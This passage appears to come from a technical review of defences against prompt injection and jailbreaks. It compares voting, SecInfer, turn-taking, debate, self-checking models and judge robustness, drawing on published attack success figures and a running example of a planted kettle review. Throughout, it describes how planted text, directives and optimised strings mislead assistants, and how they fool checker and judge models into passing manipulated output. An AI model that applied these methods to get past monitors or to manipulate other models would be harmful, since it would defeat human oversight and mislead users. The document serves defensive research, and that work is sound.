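| No defence | 54% | 7% | 70% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 47% | 28% | 29% |
| Self-consistency | 57% | 20% | 41% |
| Best-of-*N* | 57% | 45% | 13% |
| SecInfer | 58% | 54% | 0% |

Self-consistency lowered the attack success rate from 70% to 41%, but a single answer with step-by-step reasoning lowered it further. The averages exaggerate this difference somewhat, because step-by-step reasoning did very badly on two multiple-choice tasks even without an attack. On the three free-text tasks, where the two methods were about equally useful without an attack, the attack succeeded in 17% to 25% of cases against a single reasoned answer and in 34% to 45% against self-consistency. Much of the protection in this test therefore seems to have come from something other than the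 vote.

The test may also have understated how well voting works. Liu and colleagues list a temperature of 0.1 for this model, which leaves very little randomness. If they used that setting for self-consistency too, the five answers would have been nearly identical, and voting could hardly have changed the result. A higher temperature would make the answers vary more, although they would all still come from a prompt that contains the attack.

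Voting has also done poorly on small models. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested it and four other lightweight defences on open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The defences reduced the success of simple attacks, but long prompts with extended chains of reasoning consistently got past them.

### Voting with different models

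A shop could try to make the voters more independent by using models from different companies. This helps if a text that misleads one model doesn't mislead the others, but not much if the text misleads most models more than half the time.

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the Combined Attack succeeded about equally often on four undefended models from three companies. Its average success rate over the six target tasks was 62% on GPT-4o, 67% on GPT-4.1, 70% on Llama 3.1 8B and 72% on Qwen3 8B. Even if five such voters erred independently, the attacker would win the majority vote about 80% of the time. Newer models may resist this attack better, but a rival seller can also write a better one.

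*The Consensus Trap* (Jiayuan Liu, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares five models on six sets of mathematics and logic questions. Some voters' prompts included a private directive favouring one wrong answer. The mild version confidently recommends that answer, and the forceful version orders the voter to choose it. The table shows the average accuracy of groups of five voters running on the same model, first with no directive and then with the directive in all five prompts.

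| Model | No directive | Mild directive | Forceful directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 86.8% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 87.5% | 21.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91.9% | 57.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 90.2% | 63.1% | 22.6% |

The models differed widely in their reactions to the mild directive. A panel with one voter from each would contain two fairly resistant models, but the other three would still be a majority. The forceful directive worked on all five models for most questions, so mixing them would have helped little.

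Conitzer and colleagues also tested mixed groups on a smaller set of 72 questions, using forceful directives. The vote was right 18.1% of the time when three copies of Llama 3.3 70B received the directive and two copies of a smaller Llama model did not. It was right 63.9% of the time when the three voters that received the directive were three different models. The voters without the directive also differed between the two groups, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to mixing models among the voters that received it.

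This gain is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the vote was only about 1% accurate on the same two kinds of question when three Llama 3.3 70B voters had the forceful directive. The directive seems to have worked less well in the mixed-group experiment, and a more effective one might have erased much of the advantage. An attacker can also prepare for a mixed panel, because attacks can transfer from one model to another, as they did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

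### Choosing the answer that fits the task

The SecInfer defence first tries to make sure that at least one answer is clean, then looks for it, so it doesn't need most of the answers to be clean.

In the first step, the model answers the same prompt several times (five by default), each time with a system prompt chosen at random from a small set. A system prompt is the part of the input where a developer tells the model how to behave. One asks the model to break the question down, for example, and another asks it to interpret the question in a slightly unusual way. Liu and colleagues expect this to produce more varied lines of reasoning than randomness alone. Each system prompt also tells the model to finish by answering the question that came at the very beginning, which reminds it of the target task.

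The second step depends on the kind of answer the user wants. If there is a fixed set of valid answers, SecInfer discards any answer outside it and returns the most frequent of the rest. In one example, the target task was to pick the topic of a news story, and the injected task was to judge the sentiment of a film review. Four of the five answers were "negative" and one was "business". A plain vote would have returned "negative", but "negative" isn't one of the topics, so SecInfer returned "business".

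If the answer is free text, SecInfer groups similar answers and takes one from each group. A judge model then receives these answers and the user's instruction, but not the data, and picks the one that best fits the instruction. It can also reject them all.

SecInfer needs at least one clean answer, which is much easier to get than a clean majority. If an attack misleads each of five answers independently with probability 0.6, there is a 32% chance that most of them are clean and a 92% chance that at least one is. SecInfer still fails if the attack misleads all five together, which is why it varies the system prompts.

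### SecInfer's results

Liu and colleagues tested SecInfer against seven existing attacks, five written by hand and two optimised by a program. On all four models, average attack success was at most 2% for every combination of attack and target task. They ran the optimised attacks only on the two open models, because those attacks need access to a model's parameters.

The zeros are less impressive for the three multiple-choice tasks, where SecInfer can return only one of the valid options. The injected tasks ask for other things, such as a sentiment or a corrected sentence, so SecInfer can never return the attacker's answer, whatever the planted text does to the model. Accuracy under attack is a better measure for these tasks. For news topics on Llama 3.1 8B, SecInfer's accuracy was 86% without an attack, 81% under the Combined Attack and 67% under one of the optimised attacks.

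Free-text questions are a more demanding test because their results depend on the judge. On questions about a paragraph of text, the same optimised attack produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time, but it lowered the share of correct answers from 72% to 34%.

SecInfer also worked for agents, where it chooses among five proposed actions at each step. On InjecAgent, a collection of attacks meant to trigger unauthorised tool calls, attack success rates fell from 37–68% to at most 2%. On AgentDojo, the rate fell from 21% to 2%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The AgentDojo test is fairly weak because it used only one type of attack and two injected tasks.

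The defence took 0.61 seconds per sample on one graphics processor, about the same as self-consistency but seven times as long as an undefended model. Generating the five answers in parallel on five processors cut the time to 0.22 seconds.

Liu and colleagues then designed six attacks against SecInfer itself. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on news topics and on questions about a paragraph. The last column shows the highest attack success on any of the six target tasks.

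| What the attack targets | News topics correct | Paragraph questions correct | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86% | 72% | |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 51% | 0% |
| All the answers, without knowing the system prompts | 52% | 41% | 3% |
| The judge, with hand-written text | 70% | 53% | 0% |
| The judge, with optimised text | 69% | 48% | 3% |
| All the answers, by changing the entire data | 0% | 0% | 5% |
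| All the answers, knowing the system prompts | 3% | 5% | 6% |

None of the attacks often produced the answer the attacker wanted, but the last two almost completely stopped SecInfer from giving correct answers. No defence could do much about the first of these two, because it can destroy the data the user asked about. The other is more worrying, since it leaves the original data in place. With four topics to choose from, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 3% suggests that SecInfer usually found no valid answer.

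Knowing the system prompts made the difference between 52% and 3%, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the service provider should keep them secret. But relying on such secrecy goes against Kerckhoffs's principle. Like the developers of PIShield, Liu and colleagues optimised their attacks with gradients and did not try human attackers or an automated search over readable text.

### When the false answer also fits

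SecInfer assumes that the attacker wants something that doesn't answer the user's question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less effective when the target and injected tasks are of the same type. When both tasks were sentiment analysis, attack success was 90% without SecInfer and still 79% with it. An injected answer such as "negative" is also a valid answer to the user's task, so the filter keeps it, and it wins the vote if most of the answers are the same.

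The same problem helps the rival seller. A summary that calls the kettle useless is still a summary of the reviews, and the judge doesn't have the reviews to check it against. The judge might detect a problem if the answer includes reasoning that mentions the planted instruction, but otherwise it can't tell that the summary is unfair. Liu and colleagues give a summary that calls a product useless as an example of the harm they want to prevent.

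An attacker can manipulate a model without giving it an instruction. For example, a film review that starts with praise but then describes a weak plot at length may lead the model to label it negative. Liu and colleagues compare such a review to an adversarial example.

### A limit on counting final answers

Conitzer and colleagues prove that no voting rule can handle both a corrupted minority and a slightly corrupted majority if it uses only the final answers and treats all voters alike and all answers alike.

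In the proof, all honest voters give the correct answer and all corrupted voters give the same wrong answer. The voting rule must pick the correct answer more than half the time whenever fewer than half of the voters are corrupted, and at least half the time when just over half are corrupted. These requirements are stated as probabilities because the rule may use chance.

Suppose three of five voters say a kettle's body is steel and two say it is aluminium. If steel is correct, the two aluminium voters are corrupted, and the rule must choose steel more than half the time to meet the first requirement.

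If the labels are swapped, aluminium is correct and the three voters for steel are corrupted. The rule receives the same five answers, so it still chooses steel more than half the time. It therefore chooses aluminium less than half the time, which violates the second requirement. The same argument works for any number of voters, because it is impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the larger group is honest.

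A developer can avoid this limit by giving the rule more information. For example, the rule could give more weight to a voter the developer has reason to trust. SecInfer's list of valid answers also avoids the limit, because the rule no longer treats all answers alike. But if the attacker's answer is on the list, the rule must again choose between two valid answers, and the corrupted voters win if they outnumber the others.

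### Taking turns at one answer

Another way to avoid the limit is to use the voters' reasoning as well as their conclusions. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a travel assistant that consults five commercial models, three of which have hidden instructions to recommend a sponsored hotel. The other two reject the hotel because it has too few rooms for the group. An ordinary vote would still select it by three to two, even though it can't accommodate the group.

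The proposed remedy has the models write one answer together. The first model writes up to 100 tokens, the second continues from where the first stopped, and so on around the group until the answer is finished. If a clean model adds that the hotel is too small, every later model continues from text that contains this fact. The group writes five such answers in parallel and then votes on them.

Conitzer and colleagues give a condition under which this makes progress. Let *R* be the smallest average improvement from a clean model's turn and *D* the greatest average damage from a corrupted one's. If a share *ρ* of the models is corrupted, a full round improves the shared reasoning on average whenever

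(1 − *ρ*)*R* > *ρD*.

With three corrupted models out of five, this means 2*R* > 3*D*, so a clean turn must help more than one and a half times as much as a corrupted turn hurts. This is plausible in mathematics, where a correct equation is hard to dispute, but less so when the models are judging whether reviewers liked a product such as a kettle.

To see whether turns have this effect, the researchers ran 32 algebra questions on Llama 3.3 70B with three corrupted participants. After each turn, they measured how strongly the model would favour the correct answer over the planted one, given the text so far. A full round multiplied the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 1.75 on average, but only 57% of rounds helped. The gain also nearly disappeared when the scoring model saw the misleading directive. The experiment measured average changes, while *R* and *D* are worst cases, so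 it supports the idea without showing that the condition holds.

### What turn-taking gains and loses

With mild directives, turn-taking was on average 25.1 percentage points more accurate than plain voting when most of the voters were corrupted. The largest gain came on a task of tracking seven objects as they change places. With three of five voters corrupted, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 0.8% under voting to 89.1% under turn-taking. On algebra problems, it rose from 11.1% to 68.5%.

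The average difference was only 0.1 points when a minority of voters was corrupted, but some individual differences were large, in both directions. With two corrupted voters, Qwen3 30B gained 28.2 points on one logic task, while Qwen2.5 Coder 32B lost 17.1 points on algebra and 13.3 on harder mathematics.

The losses are larger with forceful directives. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when turn-taking replaces voting. Each average covers 30 pairs of model and task from *The Consensus Trap*.

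| Corrupted voters out of five | Mild directive | Forceful directive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −10.8 |
| 3 | +28.0 | +29.3 |
| 4 | +22.2 | +8.7 |

Turn-taking lets clean models correct corrupted ones, but corrupted models also write into the text that the clean ones have to continue. If two of five voters are forcefully directed, the other three can outvote them in a plain vote, while turn-taking lets the two influence everyone else. If a system faced two such voters more than about 2.7 times as often as it faced three, plain voting would give more correct answers overall. Conitzer and colleagues likewise suggest turn-taking where a corrupted majority is plausible and plain voting elsewhere.

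Adding more jointly written answers helps only if most of them are right. In tests with Llama 4 Scout and three forcefully directed voters, voting over 40 answers instead of using one raised the accuracy of turn-taking from 59.3% to 72.8%, but lowered that of independent voting from 45.9% to 27.0%. With four corrupted voters, turn-taking also became less accurate as the number of votes grew.

In a test with Mistral Small 3.1 24B, turn-taking took only slightly longer than voting, with a median of about 11.9 seconds per question compared with 10.7. Accuracy also depended on turn length in a separate experiment with three participants, two of them corrupted. Average accuracy was 9.6% with turns of ten tokens, because models kept interrupting each other's reasoning. It levelled off at 33.8% with turns of 150 to 300 tokens, then fell slightly with longer turns, which gave corrupted models more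 time to write without correction.

### No clean voters, no correction

Turn-taking needs at least one participant that hasn't read the manipulative input. The travel assistant may have two, because the hidden instructions are in separate prompts at separate companies. The shop has none if the planted review is in every voter's prompt. That case is closer to the groups in which all five voters received the directive. In those groups, Llama 3.3 70B answered only 6.3% of questions correctly with the mild version of the directive.

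The directives were also fixed. They specified which answer a corrupted model should favour, but were not adapted to the defence or designed to take over the other participants. In turn-taking, each model's output becomes part of the next model's prompt, so a corrupted model could pass on planted instructions that would corrupt a clean one. Conitzer and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

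They also leave open-ended tasks to future work. All their questions have answers that a model can check by calculation or logic, so a correction can be convincing no matter which model writes it. But a clean model that objects to an unfair kettle summary can only point to the other reviews, and the next model may give the planted review as much weight as those.

### Debate between complete answers

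Multi-agent debate also lets models see each other's reasoning, but only after each has finished its answer. Yilun Du and colleagues developed the approach to make models more accurate. In the version that Conitzer and colleagues tested, five voters each write an answer, read all five and write a revised one. A vote over the revised answers determines the final answer.

With mild directives, debate was on average 4.0 points more accurate than plain voting under a corrupted majority and 5.2 points less accurate under a corrupted minority. It was less accurate than turn-taking by 21.1 points under a corrupted majority and 5.3 points under a corrupted minority, although it could use twice as many output tokens.

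The models behind these averages reacted very differently to debate. With two corrupted voters, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B had an average accuracy of 83.3% under plain voting but 45.3% after a debate. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 96.9% to 33.6%. The clean voters must often have abandoned correct answers after reading wrong ones. With three corrupted voters, Qwen3 30B's average accuracy rose from 80.4% under voting to 91.0% after a debate. Some of the corrupted voters must have accepted the better arguments despite their instructions.

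Conitzer and colleagues also combined the two methods. The voters first wrote complete answers, then took turns revising them. Compared with ordinary debate, this raised accuracy by 14.8 points when most voters were corrupted and lowered it by 0.3 points when a minority were. Across all the settings with mild directives, the combination averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for turn-taking alone. Turn-taking may do better by itself because the wrong arguments are still incomplete when the clean models can first answer them.

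## Asking a model to check inputs and outputs for manipulation

In a vote, every model does the user's task, so one planted review can mislead them all. The shop could instead ask a model to read the reviews or the summary and report whether anything is wrong. This is self-examination, since the checker is usually another copy of the assistant's own model or one much like it. The checker can be an ordinary language model given a suitable question, unlike the classifiers that developers train on known attacks. It can run before the assistant starts its answer, while the assistant is writing, or after the answer is finished.

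### Why checking might be easier than answering

An assistant has to be helpful but also refuse harmful requests, and many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between these aims. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, point out that a language model learns to continue text plausibly. Once an answer begins by agreeing to a request, the most plausible continuation is to carry it out. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, cite research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, an attack that gets the model past those tokens avoids most of the effect of that training.

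A checker model answers one narrow question in a fresh context. If it reads only the finished answer, it may never see the prompt that misled the assistant. Phan and colleagues compared how likely three models were to call texts harmful. The two models trained to follow instructions sharply distinguished harmful from harmless text. The third, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without much safety training, also did reasonably well.

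### Checking the prompt before releasing an answer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SELFDEFEND*, run a checker alongside the assistant:

1. Send the prompt to both models at the same time.
2. Let the assistant write its answer, but hold the answer back.
3. Ask the checker whether the prompt breaks its safety rules. It replies "No" or quotes the harmful part.
4. If the reply is "No", release the answer. Otherwise, send a refusal that names the harmful part.

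The checker was tested with two versions of the question. In the direct version, it looks for any passage that might violate safety policies or show an intention to jailbreak the model. In the intent version, it first summarises the request's real purpose and then judges that summary, which should help when an attacker disguises the request.

The table averages the results over ten kinds of jailbreak. In each row, the same model served as both assistant and checker. For nine of the ten kinds of jailbreak, an attack counted as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase.

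| Model | Question | Worked on the undefended model | Passed the check | Got past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 65% | 88% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Intent | 65% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 32% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | Intent | 32% | 15% | 9% |

GPT-4 was much better at recognising these attacks than at resisting them. GPT-3.5 was worse at recognising them than at resisting them when asked the direct question, so a narrow question does not always make the job easier. The advantage of checking over answering also depends on the language. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of harmful requests in Bengali, but as a checker it passed 14.2% of the same requests with the direct question and 30.4% with the intent question.

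Wang and colleagues also measured the defence's effect on 805 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 answered 97.3% of them without the defence, 94.6% with the direct question and 97.0% with the intent question. In three of the four set-ups, more than 95% of these instructions took no longer than they did without the defence, because the checker usually finished its one-word reply before the answer was ready. The operator still has to pay for a second model to read every prompt. To lower that cost, the researchers trained the small Llama 2 7B model on GPT-4's verdicts on 38,961 prompts. With this checker protecting GPT-4, the average attack success rate was 11% with the direct question and 9% with the intent question.

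These results are now mostly of historical interest because they concern models from 2023 and early 2024. The defence was also less effective when the attacker could adapt to it. PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a request, succeeded 7% of the time against GPT-3.5 with the small direct-question checker, but 22% of the time when it could revise its prompts against the complete system.

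*SoK* (2025) tested SelfDefend on Llama 3 8B with nine jailbreaks. SelfDefend lowered average attack success from 23.7% to 16.0% with the direct question and 15.0% with the intent question. The gain is smaller partly because the undefended model already resisted most of the attacks. SelfDefend did not reduce the success of X-Teaming, an adaptive attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns. It succeeded 91% of the time without a defence, and 97% and 94% with the two versions of SelfDefend.

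False alarms depended heavily on the subject. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that a model asked the direct question wrongly flagged 3.6% of ordinary instructions but 21.6% of harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous. With the intent question, the rates were 0.9% and 8.6%. False alarms might therefore be a bigger problem for a pharmacy or a locksmith's supplier than for most shops, because their customers are more likely to make requests that sound dangerous.

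### Checking the answer while the model writes it

Checking the prompt doesn't show what the model will write, so Phan and colleagues developed Progressive Self-Reflection, which interrupts the model after every 32 tokens. The program adds a short question to the text so far and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the program removes the question and the model continues. Otherwise, the program deletes the text written since the last checkpoint that passed, and the model tries again from there or refuses.

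The method needs no second model or retraining, but it needs the model's probabilities, which many closed services don't provide. The application also has to hold back each stretch of text until it passes the check, or the user will see text that the model later retracts.

The table shows the attack success rates for two open models with no checks, with one check, and with repeated checks until the end of the answer. CodeChameleon hides a request in program code, and DeepInception hides one in layers of fiction.

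| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B: none, one, throughout | Qwen2.5 7B: none, one, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 74%, 34%, 16% | 43%, 5%, 3% |
| PAIR | 29%, 27%, 18% | 37%, 26%, 20% |
| CodeChameleon | 96%, 92%, 61% | 93%, 68%, 30% |
| DeepInception | 87%, 68%, 29% | 89%, 3%, 1% |

Even one check worked well against GCG, which appends an optimised string to a request, but much less well against PAIR, whose rewritten requests can lead to answers that look innocent for longer. Phan and colleagues write that eight checks bring the success rate of every attack on Llama below 30%, but their own results show 71% for CodeChameleon.

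Phan and colleagues' headline result for Llama, a fall in attack success from 77.5% to 5.9%, comes from one collection of harmful prompts. On prompts that disguise a request as a language game, attack success fell only from 88.6% to 46.2% on Llama and from 95.8% to 84.8% on Qwen. They acknowledge that this is because the check can detect only what the model itself recognises as harmful. The attacks also weren't designed to fool the check, so success rates may be higher for an attacker who knows about it.

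Accuracy hardly changed in summarising conversations, solving school mathematics problems and answering knowledge questions. But few of these tasks touch on dangerous subjects, so they are unlikely to reveal the kind of false alarm that SelfDefend raised.

The checks also take time. With one fixed check, Llama took 4,822 seconds to summarise a collection of harmless conversations, and attack success in a separate test was 10%. Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many checks each prompt needs. This reduced the time to about 4,000 seconds and attack success to 8%, because the model could skip checks on harmless prompts and run more on suspicious ones.

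### Checking the finished answer

LLM Self Defense (Phute et al., 2023) checks an answer after it is complete. The application puts the answer into a new prompt that asks whether the text is harmful, and a language model replies yes or no. That model doesn't receive the user's prompt. The user has to wait for both the answer and the verdict, unless the application shows the answer first and withdraws it later.

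Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, and had both models check them. The harmful answers came from requests the researchers had modified by hand. They found that the position of the question affected the results, so the table gives two false positive rates.

| Checker | Writer | Harmful answers detected, question last | Harmless answers flagged, question last | Harmless answers flagged, question first |
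|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% | 42% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% | 80% |

Asking whether a text was harmful before showing it seemed to bias Llama 2 towards finding harm, and the model even flagged an explanation of how to open a spreadsheet. Llama 2 did much better when the question came after the text, but it still flagged more than a third of GPT-3.5's harmless answers.

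Phute and colleagues say their defence reduced attack success to virtually zero, but their test was too small and too easy to support that as a general claim. It included only 50 harmless answers, so a checker that raised no false alarms in the test could still wrongly flag almost 6% of harmless answers in general. The researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, which left out borderline cases. They also tried to reproduce GCG, the strongest attack of the time, but the optimisation failed, so the test did not include it.

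Wang and colleagues later attacked this checker directly. They optimised text to make the checker label it harmless, and succeeded 99% of the time with GCG and 82% of the time with a reinforcement learning attack. Attacks on their own small checkers succeeded at most 9% of the time. In real use, an attacker would also have to get the assistant to repeat the optimised text in its answer, which makes the attack harder but not impossible.

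*SoK* tested three trained safety models, first on the prompt and then on the finished exchange, and found that the choice of model affected attack success much more than what it checked. Average attack success was 14.3% when WildGuard checked the prompt and 15.8% when it checked the exchange. The corresponding figures were 13.5% and 14.1% for GuardReasoner, and 22.7% and 22.5% for Llama Guard. These results don't support a general rule that judging the answer is safer than judging the prompt, even though the answer shows what the attack achieved.

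### An unfair summary that looks harmless

These tests concern jailbreaks, which succeed when the model gives a forbidden answer. The kettle attack instead succeeds if the rival's planted instructions get the assistant to write that buyers found the kettle useless and recommend another brand.

SelfDefend would check the shopper's request, which is an honest request for a summary. If the shop also sent the checker the ten reviews, the direct question, which mentions jailbreak intentions as well as safety rules, might expose a blatant planted instruction. It would probably pass a false review that contains no instruction. Progressive Self-Reflection would check after every 32 tokens whether the summary was harmful, and a poor opinion of a kettle is not harmful. LLM Self Defense would run much the same check on the finished summary, with the same result. All three checks can give correct answers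 without stopping the rival's manipulation.

The shop could instead ask whether the text does what the shopper requested, as SecInfer's judge does, but an unfair summary could pass that check because the shopper requested a summary. The checker needs to judge whether the summary fairly represents the ten reviews, so it has to read them all, including the tenth. It then loses the advantage of not seeing the manipulative text, and the rival can aim the same review at both the model writing the summary and the checker.

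The shop could reduce this exposure by giving the checker evidence into which the rival can insert little text. Suppose the nine honest buyers gave the kettle an average of 4.3 stars and the rival gave it one, for an overall average of about 4.0. A checker that receives this average and the summary, but not the reviews, can detect that the rating doesn't fit a summary calling the kettle "useless". This works only for claims the average covers. If the rival gets the assistant to write that the handle melts, the average can't show whether any honest buyer reported it.

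### Text written for the checker

Even a checker that never sees the reviews can still be influenced by the rival, because the planted instructions can tell the assistant to include a sentence in the summary that is meant for the checker. *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (Willison, 2022) gives an early example of an attack in which one part redirects the assistant and the other tells the detector to report that nothing has happened.

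Wang and colleagues tested their small checkers against this kind of attack. They used an automated method to search for text that would make the checker answer "No" when added to a plainly harmful request. It succeeded for 21 of 100 requests with the direct question and 17 with the intent question. They consider these rates low, but an attacker who can choose among many requests or wordings needs only one that works.

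More evidence comes from language models that grade other models' work. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews an experiment that used planted text to try to change the verdicts of five such judges on four tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded 50–68% of the time against the open models and 27–44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The most effective attack, which used a genetic algorithm to repeatedly change and recombine the best attempts so far, succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the same experiment, each model's results are based on 200 cases. The two strongest judges are now old models, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

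Attacks that worked on one open judge also worked on another 50–63% of the time. A rival seller could therefore practise on a freely available model without knowing which checker the shop uses. The same review describes a benchmark of 15 attacks and 12 models in which changing only the checker's prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A developer who tests one template may therefore learn little about the robustness of a slightly different one used in deployment.

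Some judges fail without any real attempt to persuade them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave judges responses that contained no answer. GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark as correct in up to 35% of cases. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B accepted a short phrase that only announced reasoning in as many as 60–90% of cases. These judges were grading correctness rather than looking for manipulation, so the rates don't carry over directly to manipulation checks, but they show that a large model can approve text that gives it nothing to assess.

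### Checkers that share the assistant's weaknesses

If the checker has the same weights as the assistant, both may fail on the same text. The SelfDefend results allow a rough test of this. Of 100 PAIR prompts, 33 worked on undefended GPT-4, and 11 passed GPT-4's own check with the direct question. If the two kinds of failure were independent, about four prompts would have got past both, but ten did. For TAP, a related attack, the expected number was three and the actual number was eight.

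One explanation is that the assistant and the checker share a blind spot. Another is that PAIR and TAP sometimes tone a request down until it is no longer harmful. Both the assistant and the checker would then be right to accept it, but a test that looks only for refusal phrases would count it as a successful attack. Either way, multiplying the two failure rates would have made this defence look two or three times as effective against these attacks as it was.

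A different kind of checker may miss different attacks. Phan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 14B, on which CodeChameleon still succeeded 31% of the time with self-checks throughout the answer, but never with Meta's small PromptGuard classifier instead. GCG, by contrast, succeeded more often with PromptGuard (9%) than with self-checks (1%).

Models may also judge their own writing too favourably. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models rating summaries tended to favour the ones they had written. In tests by Phute and colleagues, Llama 2 similarly flagged 9% of its own harmless answers but 38% of GPT-3.5's. For a defence, it matters more whether a checker misses its own harmful answers. Each model missed one of its own 50 harmful answers and none of the other model's, a difference far too small to prove anything.

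Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it, and sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Most safety checks are easier, because the checker only has to recognise a forbidden answer and the application can then refuse. Checking the kettle summary for fairness is closer to what Huang and colleagues studied, because the checker has to work out what a fair summary would contain from the same ten reviews that misled the assistant.

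### Giving the checkers opposing roles

In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) divide the check among three models to try to get a more balanced verdict. One argues that a text is a prompt injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third reads both arguments and decides. Wu and Maslowski compared this setup with a single checker built on the same model.

The attacks in the table are a sample of 5,000 from an email-based prompt injection contest. The harmless texts are 330 prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

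| Model | Checker | Attacks detected | Harmless texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Single | 96% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | CourtGuard | 74% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | Single | 60% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | CourtGuard | 15% | 95% |
| Phi-4-mini | Single | 17% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | CourtGuard | 26% | 99% |

With Gemma, CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms but missed many more attacks. The tradeoff was much worse with Llama, where detection fell by 45 percentage points and the share of harmless text passed rose by four. Results improved only with Phi, which still missed about three attacks in four. On a second collection, CourtGuard detected fewer jailbreaks with all three models.

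Wu and Maslowski suggest that the single checker often reaches a verdict before it gives any reasons, and may draw on knowledge that it doesn't put into words. CourtGuard's judge has to consider both sides explicitly, which protects harmless texts but depends on how well a small model can reason. Another, simpler cause may be that CourtGuard has an advocate look for the most convincing innocent explanation of every text, so when the text is an attack, the judge reads the argument the attacker would want it to read.

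The three models' opinions also aren't independent, because the two advocates read the planted text and base all their arguments on it. The tests used only fixed attacks, so nobody knows how CourtGuard would do against an attacker who writes text to influence one of the advocates. Wu and Maslowski adjusted the prompts on Gemma alone, using only 19 examples, which may have put the other two models at a disadvantage. They don't consider CourtGuard robust enough to protect a system by itself, and note that checks by local language models can take several seconds.

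### Whether more reasoning helps

A developer can give the assistant more time to detect manipulation itself instead of adding a checker. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before their answer. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 models generally resisted attacks better when they did more computation before answering.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on open models. They controlled the number of reasoning tokens by prompting a model to continue if it tried to stop early and making it answer when it reached a set limit. Their injection test put an unrelated instruction in the data and measured how often the model ignored it. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of these instructions with a limit of 100 tokens and about 75% with a limit of 16,000.

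The prompt in this test included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this rule, because a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more opportunity to recall and apply it. Step-by-step reasoning had also helped in Liu and colleagues' tests. Neither result shows that reasoning would expose a false review that contains no instruction.

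Longer reasoning did little against openly harmful requests. Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of them whatever the limit on its reasoning, in line with what Zaremba and colleagues had found for o1. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are often ambiguous, so thinking for longer doesn't bring a model closer to a clear answer. A trained checker that reasons first may do somewhat better. In the *SoK* tests, GuardReasoner had the lowest average attack success rate of any defence when it checked the prompt, at 13.5%. It was also among the slowest, and the X-Teaming attack still succeeded 92% of the time.

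Reasoning can become a weakness if outsiders can read it, because small risks add up over a long chain. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of containing something the attacker wants, such as a secret key, the chance that at least one does is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Wu and colleagues found the same trend when they examined the reasoning chains instead of the final answers. On one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of chains unaffected by the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose.

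This matters less in the kettle example than it would if the model had a secret to protect. The rival wants to change the summary, and he gains nothing if the model considers his instruction and then rejects it. But some agents call tools during their reasoning, so an instruction that influences an intermediate step can do damage even if the final answer is clean. Phan and colleagues also mention an attack from the o1 study that makes the model think less and so make more mistakes.

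### Guarding one model with another

Willison objected to this whole family of defences in September 2022, before most of these methods existed. He argued that a check that works 99% of the time isn't good enough for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Like David C later, he compared the problem with SQL injection. A developer who forgets to apply the known fix for SQL injection can see the mistake and correct it. But when a developer uses one language model to guard another, nobody fully understands either model, so the developer can't know how reliable the protection is.

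Willison also expected false alarms. For example, a translation service that rejects anything resembling a prompt injection couldn't translate his article on the subject. Gemma did raise such false alarms when used as a single checker, flagging 42% of the harmless texts that contained suspicious words.

The usual reply is that an imperfect check still makes attacks take more effort. Suppose an attempt works 30% of the time and a check stops nine out of ten attempts that would have worked. The attacker then needs about 33 attempts on average instead of about three. Two of the trained detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested had a similar effect.

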